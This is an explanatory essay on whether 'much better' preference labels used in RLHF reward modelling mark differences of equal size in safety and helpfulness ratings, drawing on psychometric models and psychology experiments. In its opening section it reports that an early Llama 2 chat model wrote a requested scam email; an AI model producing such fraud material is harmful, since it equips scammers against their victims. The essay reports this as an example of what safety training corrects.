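# Does "much better" mean the same thing for safety and for helpfulness judgments?

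## What does a "much better" label record?

Developers of AI chat systems train and test them partly on human comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt, picks the better one and often says whether it is "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Developers collect these preference-strength labels in several domains, or kinds of judgment, such as helpfulness, safety, coding and translation. They commonly use the labels to train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give each response a numerical score. Those scores then guide the training of the chat system in a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

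In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters a pair of responses as their example of "much better" for helpfulness. The prompt asks for four actions that increase the emission of oxygen, labelled with lower-case letters starting from D. The better response labels its items d to g and suggests planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. The other uses capital letters and recommends respiration and exercise, both of which consume oxygen.

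*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect of safety training with two responses to the prompt "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars." An early version of Meta's chat model wrote the email, a plea from a traveller who has lost everything to robbers. A later version refused and explained why. Raters did not label the two responses as a pair, but a safety rater would very probably have put the refusal at the top of the scale.

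The label "much better" can therefore apply both to a comparison involving a list with the wrong letters and some bad biology and to one involving a ready-made tool for fraud. Developers who pool the labels, treating ratings from different domains or groups of raters as if they were on one scale, assume that "much better" marks the same size of difference in both.

### How raters compare two responses

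Llama 2 (2023) describes its procedure in unusual detail. Raters wrote a prompt and then had to choose one of two responses, which came from different variants of the model with varying settings for randomness. They then labeled how strongly they preferred the response they had chosen. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way, in weekly batches.

The HelpSteer2 raters worked from existing prompts. They scored each response separately on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then compared the two responses. Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest labels for each pair, then averaged and rounded them. They dropped pairs where even those three labels differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878 after these steps, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1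 is perfect. A "much better" in the finished dataset is therefore a consensus among selected raters on selected pairs, and is more stable than any one person's answer.

The criteria raters apply also vary. For Llama 2, helpfulness meant how well a response fulfils the request and provides the information wanted. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2023) left more to taste, asking for "whatever answer you personally find more useful". HelpSteer2 raters had a ranked checklist that put following the prompt's instructions first, ahead of correctness, formatting and clarity.

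Safety raters apply a policy. At Meta, they wrote prompts they thought could provoke unsafe behaviour, then selected the safest response under guidelines on crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety rankings, used a stricter rule that required raters to rank every unsafe answer behind every safe one and treated any other order as a logical error.

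The instructions differ because the two judgments can conflict. Detailed directions for making a bomb are helpful to someone who wants to make one, but they are unsafe. Likewise, in the scam-email pair, a rater who judged only whether the response did what the user asked would prefer the email. If raters were told only to pick the better response, each would have to decide alone how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Touvron and colleagues separated the tasks so that they could give specific guidance on each.

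Most safety comparisons are less stark than that one. Meta's safety raters also recorded which responses were safe. In 18% of the safety data the preferred response was safe and the other was not; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out pairs in which a rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. So in about four pairs out of five, raters were grading the difference between two safe responses or two unsafe ones. Under the *BeaverTails* instructions, when both answers are safe, one with more advice, objective facts and legal grounding counts as safer than a flat refusal, which is close to a judgment of helpfulness.

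### The wording of two scales

| Rank | Llama 2 | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | significantly better | much better |
| | better | better |
| | slightly better | slightly better |
| Weakest | negligibly better / unsure | (no such option) |
| Outside the scale | (no such option) | neither response is valid |

Llama 2 raters picked a response and then one of four strengths. The HelpSteer scale merges the two steps into seven options: three strengths in favour of each response, plus one for when both are too bad to compare. It has no option for a tie because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from staying neutral and make them look closely at small differences. The table lines up the two scales by rank, but a HelpSteer rater with a nearly even pair must choose "slightly better" where a Llama 2 rater could choose "negligibly better", so even "slightly better",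 which appears on both scales, may not cover the same pairs.

HelpSteer2 raters also had written definitions. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, when the responses do not differ in correctness or in following instructions. "Better" covers several situations, including when one response is clearly better but the other is still appropriate. "Much better" applies if one answer is correct and the other is not, if one follows all the instructions and the other does not, or if there are major differences in readability and formatting. These definitions are mostly about the kind of difference, so a wrong date in a history answer and a wrong dose in a medical one both meet the first condition for "much better", even if their consequences are very different.

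### Who uses and collects strength labels

Developers can use strength labels to give strongly preferred pairs more weight in training, or to require the reward model to separate their scores by a wider margin. Others use the labels to filter data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, tested its model only on "much better" pairs because people judged them more consistently. When ten participants repeated their judgments three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9% of 46 "much better" pairs and 58.6% of 29 "slightly better" pairs, though a gap of that size could be chance. Strength labels are also used to score finished systems. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), raters compared pieces of writing on a five-level preference scale, once for how well they followed the constraints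 and once for overall quality. Some developers collect the strength and then discard it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes early work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale but gave the reward model only the winner of each pair.

The HelpSteer series is the largest recent public collection of these labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the seven options and provides 40,476 labelled pairs covering general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Specialist rater pools (groups of people recruited, trained or instructed in the same way) labelled the last three types. The coding pool had to check comments and coding style, and the multilingual pool had to penalise answers in the wrong language. The dataset largely leaves out safety because the team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses. *ResponseRank*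 (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, to study learning from preference strength. MultiPref comes closer to covering both domains because its raters gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, along with an explicit strength.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on a pool of HelpSteer3, public votes from a chatbot comparison site and a synthetic set of safety examples, all with one ranking score from 1 ("response 1 is far superior") to 6 (response 2 is far superior). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the mixture, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) added newly collected preference data. It is harder to establish what other laboratories do. Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human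 preference data and the methods behind it.

### Ordered labels and measured distances

"Much better" ranks above "better", which ranks above "slightly better", so the labels form an ordinal scale, which records only order. An interval scale, such as the one on a thermometer, also has equal steps, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. The wording of the labels doesn't guarantee that the step from "slightly better" to "better" equals the step from "better" to "much better".

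When labels are coded as numbers, the distances between them come from whoever chose the numbers, not from the raters. HelpSteer codes its answers −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, so the distance from "response 1 is slightly better" to "response 2 is slightly better" is two units, the same as from "slightly better" to "much better". *Nemotron 3 Nano* numbers the labels from 1 to 6, so the distance between the two "slightly better" labels is only one unit. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise object to fixed margins and weights because developers pick those numbers by intuition, with no model of how people arrive at a label.

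HelpSteer2 allows a partial check within helpfulness, because its raters also scored each response separately. The labels correlate closely (0.90) with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. Slight preferences most often went with a difference of one point (58.0%), and strong ones nearly always with three or four (93.4%). This doesn't establish that "much better" is worth at least three times "slightly better", because the five-point scores are ordinal too, and the spacing between them is unknown. The scores are also coarse, since 45.5% of pairs with identical helpfulness scores still drew a consistent preference.

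### From a reward gap to a label

To ask whether two labels mark the same amount, one needs a model with an amount in it. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives responses A and B the underlying scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and makes the chance that a rater prefers A depend only on the reward gap, $g = r_A - r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

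A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1.5 gives 82%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. A reward model learns scores that make the observed choices likely. Each score combines many qualities into a single number, and *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among them.

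Bradley-Terry predicts who wins and has no place for "slightly" or "much". The cumulative logit model adds one. It supposes that a rater perceives a difference

$$D = g + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a logistic distribution. The noise stands for everything that makes judgments of the same pair vary, such as inattention, mood or differences between raters. There is plenty of it. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), human graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of the company's preference data.

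The rater then turns $D$ into a label by means of thresholds, the sizes of perceived difference at which one label gives way to the next. The six HelpSteer comparisons need five thresholds. Suppose they lie at −2.5, −1, 0, 1 and 2.5, with positive values favouring A. A rater who perceives a difference of 1.8 says "A is better", and one who perceives 2.6 says "A is much better". The probability that $D$ falls below a threshold $t$ is $\sigma(t - g)$, so the probability of a label is the value at its upper threshold minus the value at its lower one. For a reward gap of 1.5:

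| Label | Perceived difference | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 2.5 | $1 - \sigma(1)$ | 26.9% |
| A better | 1 to 2.5 | $\sigma(1) - \sigma(-0.5)$ | 35.4% |
| A slightly better | 0 to 1 | $\sigma(-0.5) - \sigma(-1.5)$ | 19.5% |
| B slightly better | −1 to 0 | $\sigma(-1.5) - \sigma(-2.5)$ | 10.7% |
| B better | −2.5 to −1 | $\sigma(-2.5) - \sigma(-4)$ | 5.8% |
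| B much better | below −2.5 | $\sigma(-4)$ | 1.8% |

The first three rows add up to 82%, the Bradley-Terry figure for the same gap. One pair can receive any of the six labels, so a single "much better" is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

Afsharrad and colleagues built reward models on this principle, adding a band around zero for responses that are about equal. Their models learn the scores and the thresholds together. If swapping the two responses only reverses the label, the thresholds for A and B mirror each other, as in the table. The versions with this symmetry usually performed best. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, such a model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time.

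If the gap stays at 1.5 but the top threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.5, as if a rater reserved "much better" for more serious cases, the probability of "A much better" drops from 26.9% to 11.9%, while A still wins 82% of the time. If the gap then widens to 2.5, the probability returns to 26.9%. The label records where a perceived difference falls relative to a threshold, so equal rates of "much better" can come from unequal gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues fit a single set of thresholds to each dataset, so for HelpSteer3 they assume that the coding, multilingual and general pools share the same thresholds.

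## Why might the same words mark differences of different sizes?

People use words like "large" and "severe" relative to whatever else they have in mind, and psychologists have studied for decades how those comparisons change ratings. Several of the mechanisms they describe could lead safety and helpfulness raters to set different thresholds for labels like "much better". The experiments used dots, coins, faces and legal cases rather than AI responses, so applying their findings to preference-strength labels is an inference.

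The direction in which the thresholds move matters, and so does whether they move in proportion. Suppose "better" starts at a perceived difference of 1 and "much better" at 2.5. If both thresholds double, to 2 and 5, one conversion factor would make the two domains comparable again. No single factor would work if only the "much better" threshold moved, for instance to 3.5.

### The range and frequency of cases

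In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci, a psychologist, sets out range-frequency theory. A rating, on this theory, is a compromise between an item's position in the range of items the person has seen and its rank among them:

$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

$R_i$ is the proportion of the range that lies below item $i$, $F_i$ is the item's percentile rank written as a fraction, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

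In a 1968 experiment, participants turned over cards to win small sums and rated each win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents, but the first gave a mean rating of 4.5 and the second 3.4. The theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5 when $w$ is 0.5. Parducci also lists ten similar comparisons, on things such as the size of squares and the sweetness of drinks. In all ten, an item near the middle of the range got a higher rating when low items were more common, by 11% to 42% of the scale's length.

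For preference labels, the "items" are the differences between paired responses. In the table's invented example, raters give range and frequency equal weight and divide the judgment scale into three equal parts, one for each label.

| Differences the rater has seen | "Better" starts at | "Much better" starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8, evenly spread | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 0 to 16, evenly spread | 5.3 | 10.7 |
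| 0 to 8, with four in five below 2 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 0 to 16, with four in five below 2 | 1.4 | 7.3 |

Doubling the range doubles both thresholds. Crowding the pairs near zero lowers both, but unevenly. With both changes, "better" starts at a smaller difference than in the first row, and "much better" starts at a larger one.

Safety data could plausibly resemble the last row. In most of Meta's safety pairs, both responses were safe or both were unsafe, so small differences were probably common. The other pairs included some stark contrasts. The threshold for "much better" would then rise if those contrasts were extreme enough, and fall otherwise.

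Parducci's participants rated one item at a time. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) used a task closer to preference labeling. Students compared dot patterns in pairs, using phrases such as "darker", "much darker" and "very much darker". Some students saw mostly sparse patterns and others saw mostly dense ones. This mix had a large effect when other students rated the patterns singly. The ratings for 12 and 18 dots were further apart than those for 60 and 90 dots when most patterns were sparse, and closer together when most were dense. If the mix had changed how dark the patterns looked, the two groups comparing pairs should have disagreed about which differences were larger, but they ranked the differences in much the same way. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the mix changed how people turned their impressions into answers, but not the impressions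 themselves. In the cumulative logit model, that corresponds to moving the thresholds while the reward gaps stay the same.

When they had students compare the darkness of dots with the size of circles, however, the range and spacing of the patterns changed the estimated impressions too. A rater who has to weigh safety against helpfulness in one overall preference makes a similar comparison, so context might alter the difference the rater perceives as well as the label. Memory could have the same effect. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again* reports that the values people recalled depended on how closely spaced the values they had seen were. It proposes that comparing items distorts the memory of them, which would change the remembered amount rather than the use of words.

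### Judging a case against its own kind

Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) uses this example to introduce category-bound judgment, in which people compare an eagle with other birds and a cabin with other buildings without noticing that they have chosen a comparison. The paper argues that people judge harms the same way, comparing a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries, so their judgments don't reflect that one kind of harm is graver than the other.

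To test this, the team gave 1,035 jury-eligible Texans short legal cases in which a company had caused either a physical injury or a financial loss. In the first case of one pair, a childproof cap failed and a child needed hospital care. In the second, a firm sold repainted cars as new. Each person judged one case alone, then compared it with a case of the other kind and judged the new case. Some rated how severe the punishment should be, and others set punitive damages in dollars.

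The median award for the injury cases was $1 million when people saw them alone and $2.25 million when they saw them after a financial case. Awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. The severity ratings followed the same pattern. Sunstein and colleagues call it a judgment reversal when a comparison changes the ranking that separate judgments had produced.

Suppose safety raters compare a scam email with other unsafe responses, and helpfulness raters compare a badly lettered list with other flawed answers. If people consider safety failures more serious, a safety difference would have to be larger on a common scale for raters to choose "much better". In the simplest version of this idea, raters judge everything in a category by the same standard, so the thresholds for all the safety labels would rise by the same factor. The jury experiment can't confirm that the increase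 is uniform, because it measured how far whole categories moved, not the spacing between the rating steps.

The form of the question may also explain some of the rise in awards. People had to compare the new case with the earlier one, and Sunstein and colleagues note that a contrast seems larger when the more prominent item is the one being compared. More fundamentally, they question whether people have a consistent ranking of different harms at all. If people form these rankings on the spot, there may be no settled answer to how much safety difference equals a given difference in helpfulness, and raters who see both domains together would be partly creating an answer.

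### Standards that shift with the group

The psychologists Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis studied a related effect in judgments of people. A woman described as "tall" is usually shorter than a man described as "tall", because people judge women and men by different standards. In *Stereotypes and Standards of Judgment* (1991), Biernat, Manis and Nelson asked participants to judge the heights of men and women in photographs, some in feet and inches and others on a scale of words. The difference between the sexes was larger in inches than in words, because participants who used words judged each person's height relative to others of the same sex.

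The standard here comes from what people expect of a group, so it could affect a rater's first label, whereas in range-frequency theory the rater needs to have seen some cases. A safety rater who expects huge differences between responses would raise the threshold for "much better", and one who expects only minor differences would lower it. If the expected spread rescales the whole set of labels, the result is a uniform stretch. Raters could also hold separate standards for separate subjects, such as weapons and medical advice, and then each subject would have its own stretch.

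Biernat and Manis's account and the jury experiment have different implications for using numbers instead of words. In the height study, judgments in inches showed a difference that verbal ratings did not. In the jury experiment, dollar amounts shifted along with the ratings, which Sunstein and colleagues took to mean that the outrage itself depends on the category. If they are right, replacing "much better" with a number would not be enough to make safety and helpfulness judgments comparable.

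### When unsafe responses become rare

A category can also widen as its members become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell in stages from 50% to 6%. By the end, they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mix did not change their judgments. In further studies, the category widened even when participants were warned that blue dots would become rarer, told to be consistent, or offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common, the category shrank.

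In the study closest to safety rating, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals.

Similarly, as chat models improve and blatantly unsafe responses become rare, raters might start to count borderline responses as unsafe. They might then call a clearly safe response "much better" than a borderline one instead of "slightly better", which amounts to a lower threshold for that pair. But they might see less difference between a borderline response and a blatantly unsafe one, because both would now count as unsafe. The shift would mainly affect pairs with a borderline response, and it could build up over successive batches from the same raters. Levari and colleagues asked only yes-or-no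 questions about single items, so extending their result to graded comparisons is a guess.

Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysed answers from 51 people, who each did the task with and without feedback after every answer. As blue dots became less common, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. The suggested reason is that people without feedback notice how rarely they are saying "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. Safety raters whose supervisors often correct them for being too strict could therefore raise their threshold for calling a response unsafe. Occasional checks on a sample of labels provide far less feedback than the experiment did, so it is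 hard to say which tendency would be stronger in practice.

Researchers also disagree about whether this is a separate mechanism. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, explain that range-frequency theory can account for it, because when blue dots are rare, an ambiguous dot ranks higher among the dots the person has seen. They cite a 2022 study by Levari in which widening the range of the rare category at the same time reduced or removed the effect, as the theory predicts. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that a rival model, in which people continually adjust their criterion, also predicts the colour results. It also reports that changing the mix altered how similar the colours seemed even when nobody had to name them, which counts against any account in which only the use of the label changes.

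According to Albrecht and Spektor, the effect seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's. Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, do not show it.

One attempt to repeat the women's body-size result also failed. The original experiment by Devine and colleagues had 419 participants, and those who saw thin bodies more and more often became more likely to call ambiguous ones overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology studies, ran it again with 201 women and found a much smaller effect in the same direction, which could have been chance. The failure is weak evidence against the idea, because the pictures most likely to change category appeared very rarely and the sample was probably too small. Still, it suggests that a shift that is easy to produce with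 coloured dots may be harder to detect in more complicated judgments.

### A safety line and degrees of helpfulness

Safety policies often draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, whereas a response can nearly always be a little more or less helpful. Raters who have a line in mind may see a large difference between two responses just because they fall on opposite sides of it.

If harmfulness is scored from 0 to 10 and the policy prohibits anything above 5, responses at 4.8 and 5.2 are 0.4 apart, but only the first is allowed. Responses at 6 and 9 are 3 apart, and both are prohibited. A rater who thinks mainly about the limit could call the 4.8 response "much better" than the 5.2, but the 6 only "slightly better" than the 9. The threshold for "much better" would then be lower than for helpfulness when the responses fall on opposite sides of the limit, and higher when they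 fall on the same side. This is harder to handle than an ordinary uneven shift in the thresholds, because the label depends on where the responses are relative to the limit as well as how far apart they are, so no single set of safety thresholds fits both pairs.

The line would affect some datasets more than others. In most of Meta's pairs, both responses fell on the same side of the line, so a rater thinking this way would seldom have used the strongest label. A developer who collected mainly borderline prompts could get many more "much better" labels from smaller differences.

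Alternatively, crossing the line may be a large difference in what the developer wants to measure, as when only one of two answers includes the step that makes a weapon work. In that case, the reward gap is large and the threshold has not moved.

The contrast between the domains isn't absolute either. HelpSteer2's definition of "much better" includes a line between correct and incorrect answers, and people grade many harms by degree. Rottman and Young (2019) found that moral judgments of harmful acts, such as violence and maltreatment, depended heavily on how much harm there was and how often it happened. Judgments of what they call purity violations, such as sacrilege and deviant sexual acts, depended much less on these factors. If the same holds for raters reading AI responses, they may grade violent content by its severity and judge sexual content more by whether it crosses a line. The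 uneven shift would then differ between harm types within the safety data. But Rottman and Young's participants were judging acts, while a rater judging a response has to consider both what it describes and what someone could do with it.

### Instructions that define the labels differently

Developers can also move a threshold by writing a different guide. A safety guide that illustrated "much better" with the scam email and the refusal would set a much higher threshold than HelpSteer2's definition does. If the guide instead defined every safe response as "much better" than every unsafe one, the threshold would be very low for pairs close to the line between safe and unsafe.

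Even examples meant only to explain a scale can change how people use it. In another part of their dot experiments, Mellers and Birnbaum gave a standard pattern the value 100 and asked students to give the other patterns numbers in proportion to their darkness. Some students saw instructions with examples up to 300, and others saw examples up to 900. Students could use any number they liked, but when the lightest pattern was the standard, those who saw the larger examples gave much higher numbers on average.

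An extreme example can stretch much of the rating scale, though not necessarily by the same factor at every point. A written definition can affect a single label. If the safety guide redefines "much better" but not "slightly better", the threshold for "much better" can move while the other stays where it was. Whether that threshold rises or falls depends on the wording, so the safety and helpfulness guides have to be compared label by label.

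## What would have to be equal for the labels to mean the same?

An exam can compare two groups of students fairly only if equally able students get the same range of marks in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition, which he credits to Mellenbergh. If $x$ is the observed answer, $w$ the underlying amount it is supposed to measure and $v$ the group, then invariance holds when

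$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

for every combination of the three. $F$ is the distribution of answers, so the equation means that people with the same underlying amount have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

For preference-strength labels, the answer is the label, the underlying amount is the reward gap $g$, and the group is the domain:

$$P(\text{label} \mid g, \text{domain}) = P(\text{label} \mid g)$$

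A helpfulness pair and a safety pair with the same reward gap must have the same probability of receiving each label, including "much better". Meredith proves that this condition holds exactly when knowing the domain doesn't help predict the label once the gap is known.

Suppose a scale has a middle option, "about the same", and three strengths on each side. Suppose also that "slightly better", "better" and "much better" start at perceived differences of 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4 for helpfulness, and at 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 for safety. With a reward gap of 1.5 and the logistic noise of the cumulative logit model, raters call the higher-reward response "much better" with probability $1 - \sigma(2.4 - 1.5) = 0.29$ for helpfulness and $1 - \sigma(1.6 - 1.5) = 0.48$ for safety. Invariance fails because the same reward gap gives the label a different probability in each domain.

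Invariance between two broad groups also doesn't guarantee invariance within them. Meredith's example is a test that works the same way for men and women but not for different age groups within each sex. Similarly, "much better" could mean the same thing for helpfulness and safety overall but different things for violence and bias.

### Pairs, noise, thresholds and the quality judged

The frequency of each label can differ between domains because raters see different pairs. If more of the safety pairs have large gaps between the two responses, "much better" will be more common there. This doesn't violate invariance, which only concerns pairs with equal gaps.

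Rater noise can differ too. To allow for this, the model needs a noise size $s$, so that the perceived difference is $D = g + s\varepsilon$ and the chance of exceeding a threshold $t$ is

$$P(D > t) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{g - t}{s}\right)$$

Suppose both domains use the helpfulness thresholds above, but safety raters are twice as noisy. At a gap of 1.5, the chance that the better response is rated "much better" rises from 29% to 39%, and the same chance for the worse response rises from 2% to 12%. Unequal noise breaks invariance even when the thresholds are identical. Meredith also shows this for hiring, where equally qualified applicants have different chances of getting the job if a test is noisier for one group. Noise can also vary within a domain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a model in which noise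 varies with the context and has to be estimated along with the rewards.

The thresholds can differ for any of the psychological reasons already described, or because the rater pools have different habits. According to *PEBS* (2026), which deals with scores from 0 to 100, some raters stretch the scale and others compress it, and a reward model trained on all of them fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one. Statisticians have long had models that allow for such differences. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes some in which the thresholds depend on the person judging or on the objects compared.

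Finally, raters may be judging different qualities. A safety rater comparing two harmless answers may prefer the more informative one, while a rater comparing two dangerous answers thinks about injuries. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving human personality tests to language models with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that when invariance fails between two groups, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures is different in each group. If safety and helpfulness labels reflect different qualities, correcting for the difference is not enough. Meredith's definition compares answers at equal underlying amounts, so someone first has to decide what makes a safety gap equal to a helpfulness gap.

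### Why label counts prove so little

If one domain has more "much better" labels, its threshold for the label may be lower, or the differences between its responses may be larger. *Causal identification with subjective outcomes* (Goff, 2022) discusses the same problem in surveys of happiness. If more rich people than poor people say they are satisfied with life, the rich may be happier, or they may need less happiness to say so.

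The two-domain example can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose every pair has a gap of 1.5, and the order of the responses is random. The table shows how often raters would use each strength, whichever response they preferred, excluding "about the same" ratings.

| Label | Helpfulness thresholds, all gaps 1.5 | Safety thresholds, all gaps 1.5 | Helpfulness thresholds, different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
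| Slightly better | 28% | 21% | 21% |
| Better | 37% | 20% | 20% |
| Much better | 35% | 59% | 59% |

In the last column, the thresholds are still 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4, but 52% of the pairs have equally good responses (a gap of 0) and 48% have a gap of 4.8. This mix gives the same percentages as the lower safety thresholds. An analyst who saw only the percentages could not tell whether the safety raters had lower thresholds or saw different pairs.

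The share of "about the same" answers would be 12% with the safety thresholds and 11% with the different pairs. An analyst could use this small difference to tell the two explanations apart only if they already knew the size and shape of the noise.

Sharing thresholds doesn't make the counts easy to interpret either. Goff summarises a result by Bond and Lang (2019) that even when two groups turn happiness into answers in the same way, the group with higher answers all along the scale can have lower average happiness. This can happen because the top category doesn't record how far above the threshold anyone is. Similarly, a domain with more "much better" labels could have a smaller average gap.

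Researchers often address such problems by asking several questions about the same thing, so that an odd pattern on one of them stands out. But a preference-strength label usually comes from a single question. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, tries to compare countries on a single question about happiness. His method needs extra assumptions, including a penalty that pulls the countries' estimates together, and even then he can't tell whether Indonesians are happier than people elsewhere or just tend to give higher answers.

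### The zero point and the unit

Better data can settle only some of this, because under the model's formula, any change that leaves $(g - t)/s$ the same also leaves every label probability the same.

One such change is adding the same number to all the gaps and thresholds. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (Wieditz, 2024) explains that this makes the zero point arbitrary in an ordinary survey question. But comparisons have a natural zero, where the two responses are equally good, and developers can locate it by randomising the order. The response shown first is then no better on average than the second, so if raters favour it overall, the cause is its position, and an analyst can correct for that. The thresholds for A and B then have to mirror each other, as Afsharrad and colleagues prove, and adding a constant would break that symmetry.

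This zero means that the two responses don't differ, but it doesn't show how good either of them is. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical preferences when one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Similarly, the gap between two dangerous responses can be the same size as the gap between two harmless ones.

Randomising the order does not set the unit, because $(g - t)/s$ stays the same if the gaps, thresholds and noise all double. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for a reward model with normally distributed noise. The data determine only the ratios of the gap and the threshold to the noise.

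The Bradley-Terry model hides this problem because it fixes the size of the noise, which makes the noise the unit of measurement. This is harmless within one domain, but two domains with different amounts of noise end up with different units. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) gives a similar example, in which researchers measure one group in miles and the other in kilometres, then compare the averages.

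Suppose that the true thresholds are 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4 in both domains, that safety raters are twice as noisy as helpfulness raters, and that an analyst sets the noise to 1 in both. The estimated safety thresholds will be 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, so safety raters will seem to use "much better" too freely. Wu and Estabrook (2016) warn about this kind of mistake in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*. A choice that only sets the scale when each group has its own thresholds can become a real restriction once the analyst requires the thresholds to be equal, and different choices can then lead to different conclusions.

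The ratios between thresholds avoid the problem, because the noise cancels out:

| Domain | Thresholds divided by noise | "Better" ÷ "slightly better" | "Much better" ÷ "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety, same thresholds but twice the noise | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety, lower thresholds and equal noise | 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |

No difference in noise can turn ratios of 3 and 6 into 2.5 and 4, so the last row would be evidence that the thresholds themselves differ. A scale with $K$ positive thresholds gives $K$ numbers per domain. Estimating the unknown ratio of the two noise levels takes one of them, which leaves $K - 1$ ratios to test. Llama 2's four strengths have three positive thresholds, so two ratios can be tested. The HelpSteer scale has two positive thresholds, because the line between "A slightly better" and "B slightly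 better" is at zero, so only one ratio can be tested. A scale with just "better" and "much better" has one positive threshold and no ratio to test.

If safety raters compare each failure only with other safety failures, all their thresholds might rise by the same factor. The ratios between thresholds would stay the same, and the labels would look just like those of raters with ordinary thresholds and less noise. An uneven shift, such as a change to the threshold for "much better" alone, would change the ratios. An analyst can therefore rule out common thresholds if the ratios differ, but can't confirm them from matching ratios without also knowing how the noise compares.

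Fang and colleagues supply the missing unit by adding judgments of single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. The distance between the thresholds is the unit. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. To connect two domains this way, the thresholds would have to be equally far apart in both, and whether they are is the original question in another form.

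### Why one rating per pair is not enough

To measure the thresholds, an analyst also needs a way to separate them from the gaps. If each pair has a single label and the model can fit any gap to each pair, the thresholds could be almost anywhere. For a pair labelled "better", the model can put the gap midway between the thresholds for "better" and "much better", wherever those thresholds are.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that there is no finite best answer when such a model is fitted by maximum likelihood and every gap falls in the right interval for its label, because multiplying all the gaps and thresholds by any number above 1 improves the fit. Their reward models calculate scores from the text instead of giving each pair a free gap, but when they trained one without a penalty on large thresholds, the thresholds kept growing. The penalty stops this by limiting the thresholds and, with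 them, the scores, so the fitted numbers depend partly on its strength. This is another reason not to compare raw thresholds from separately trained models.

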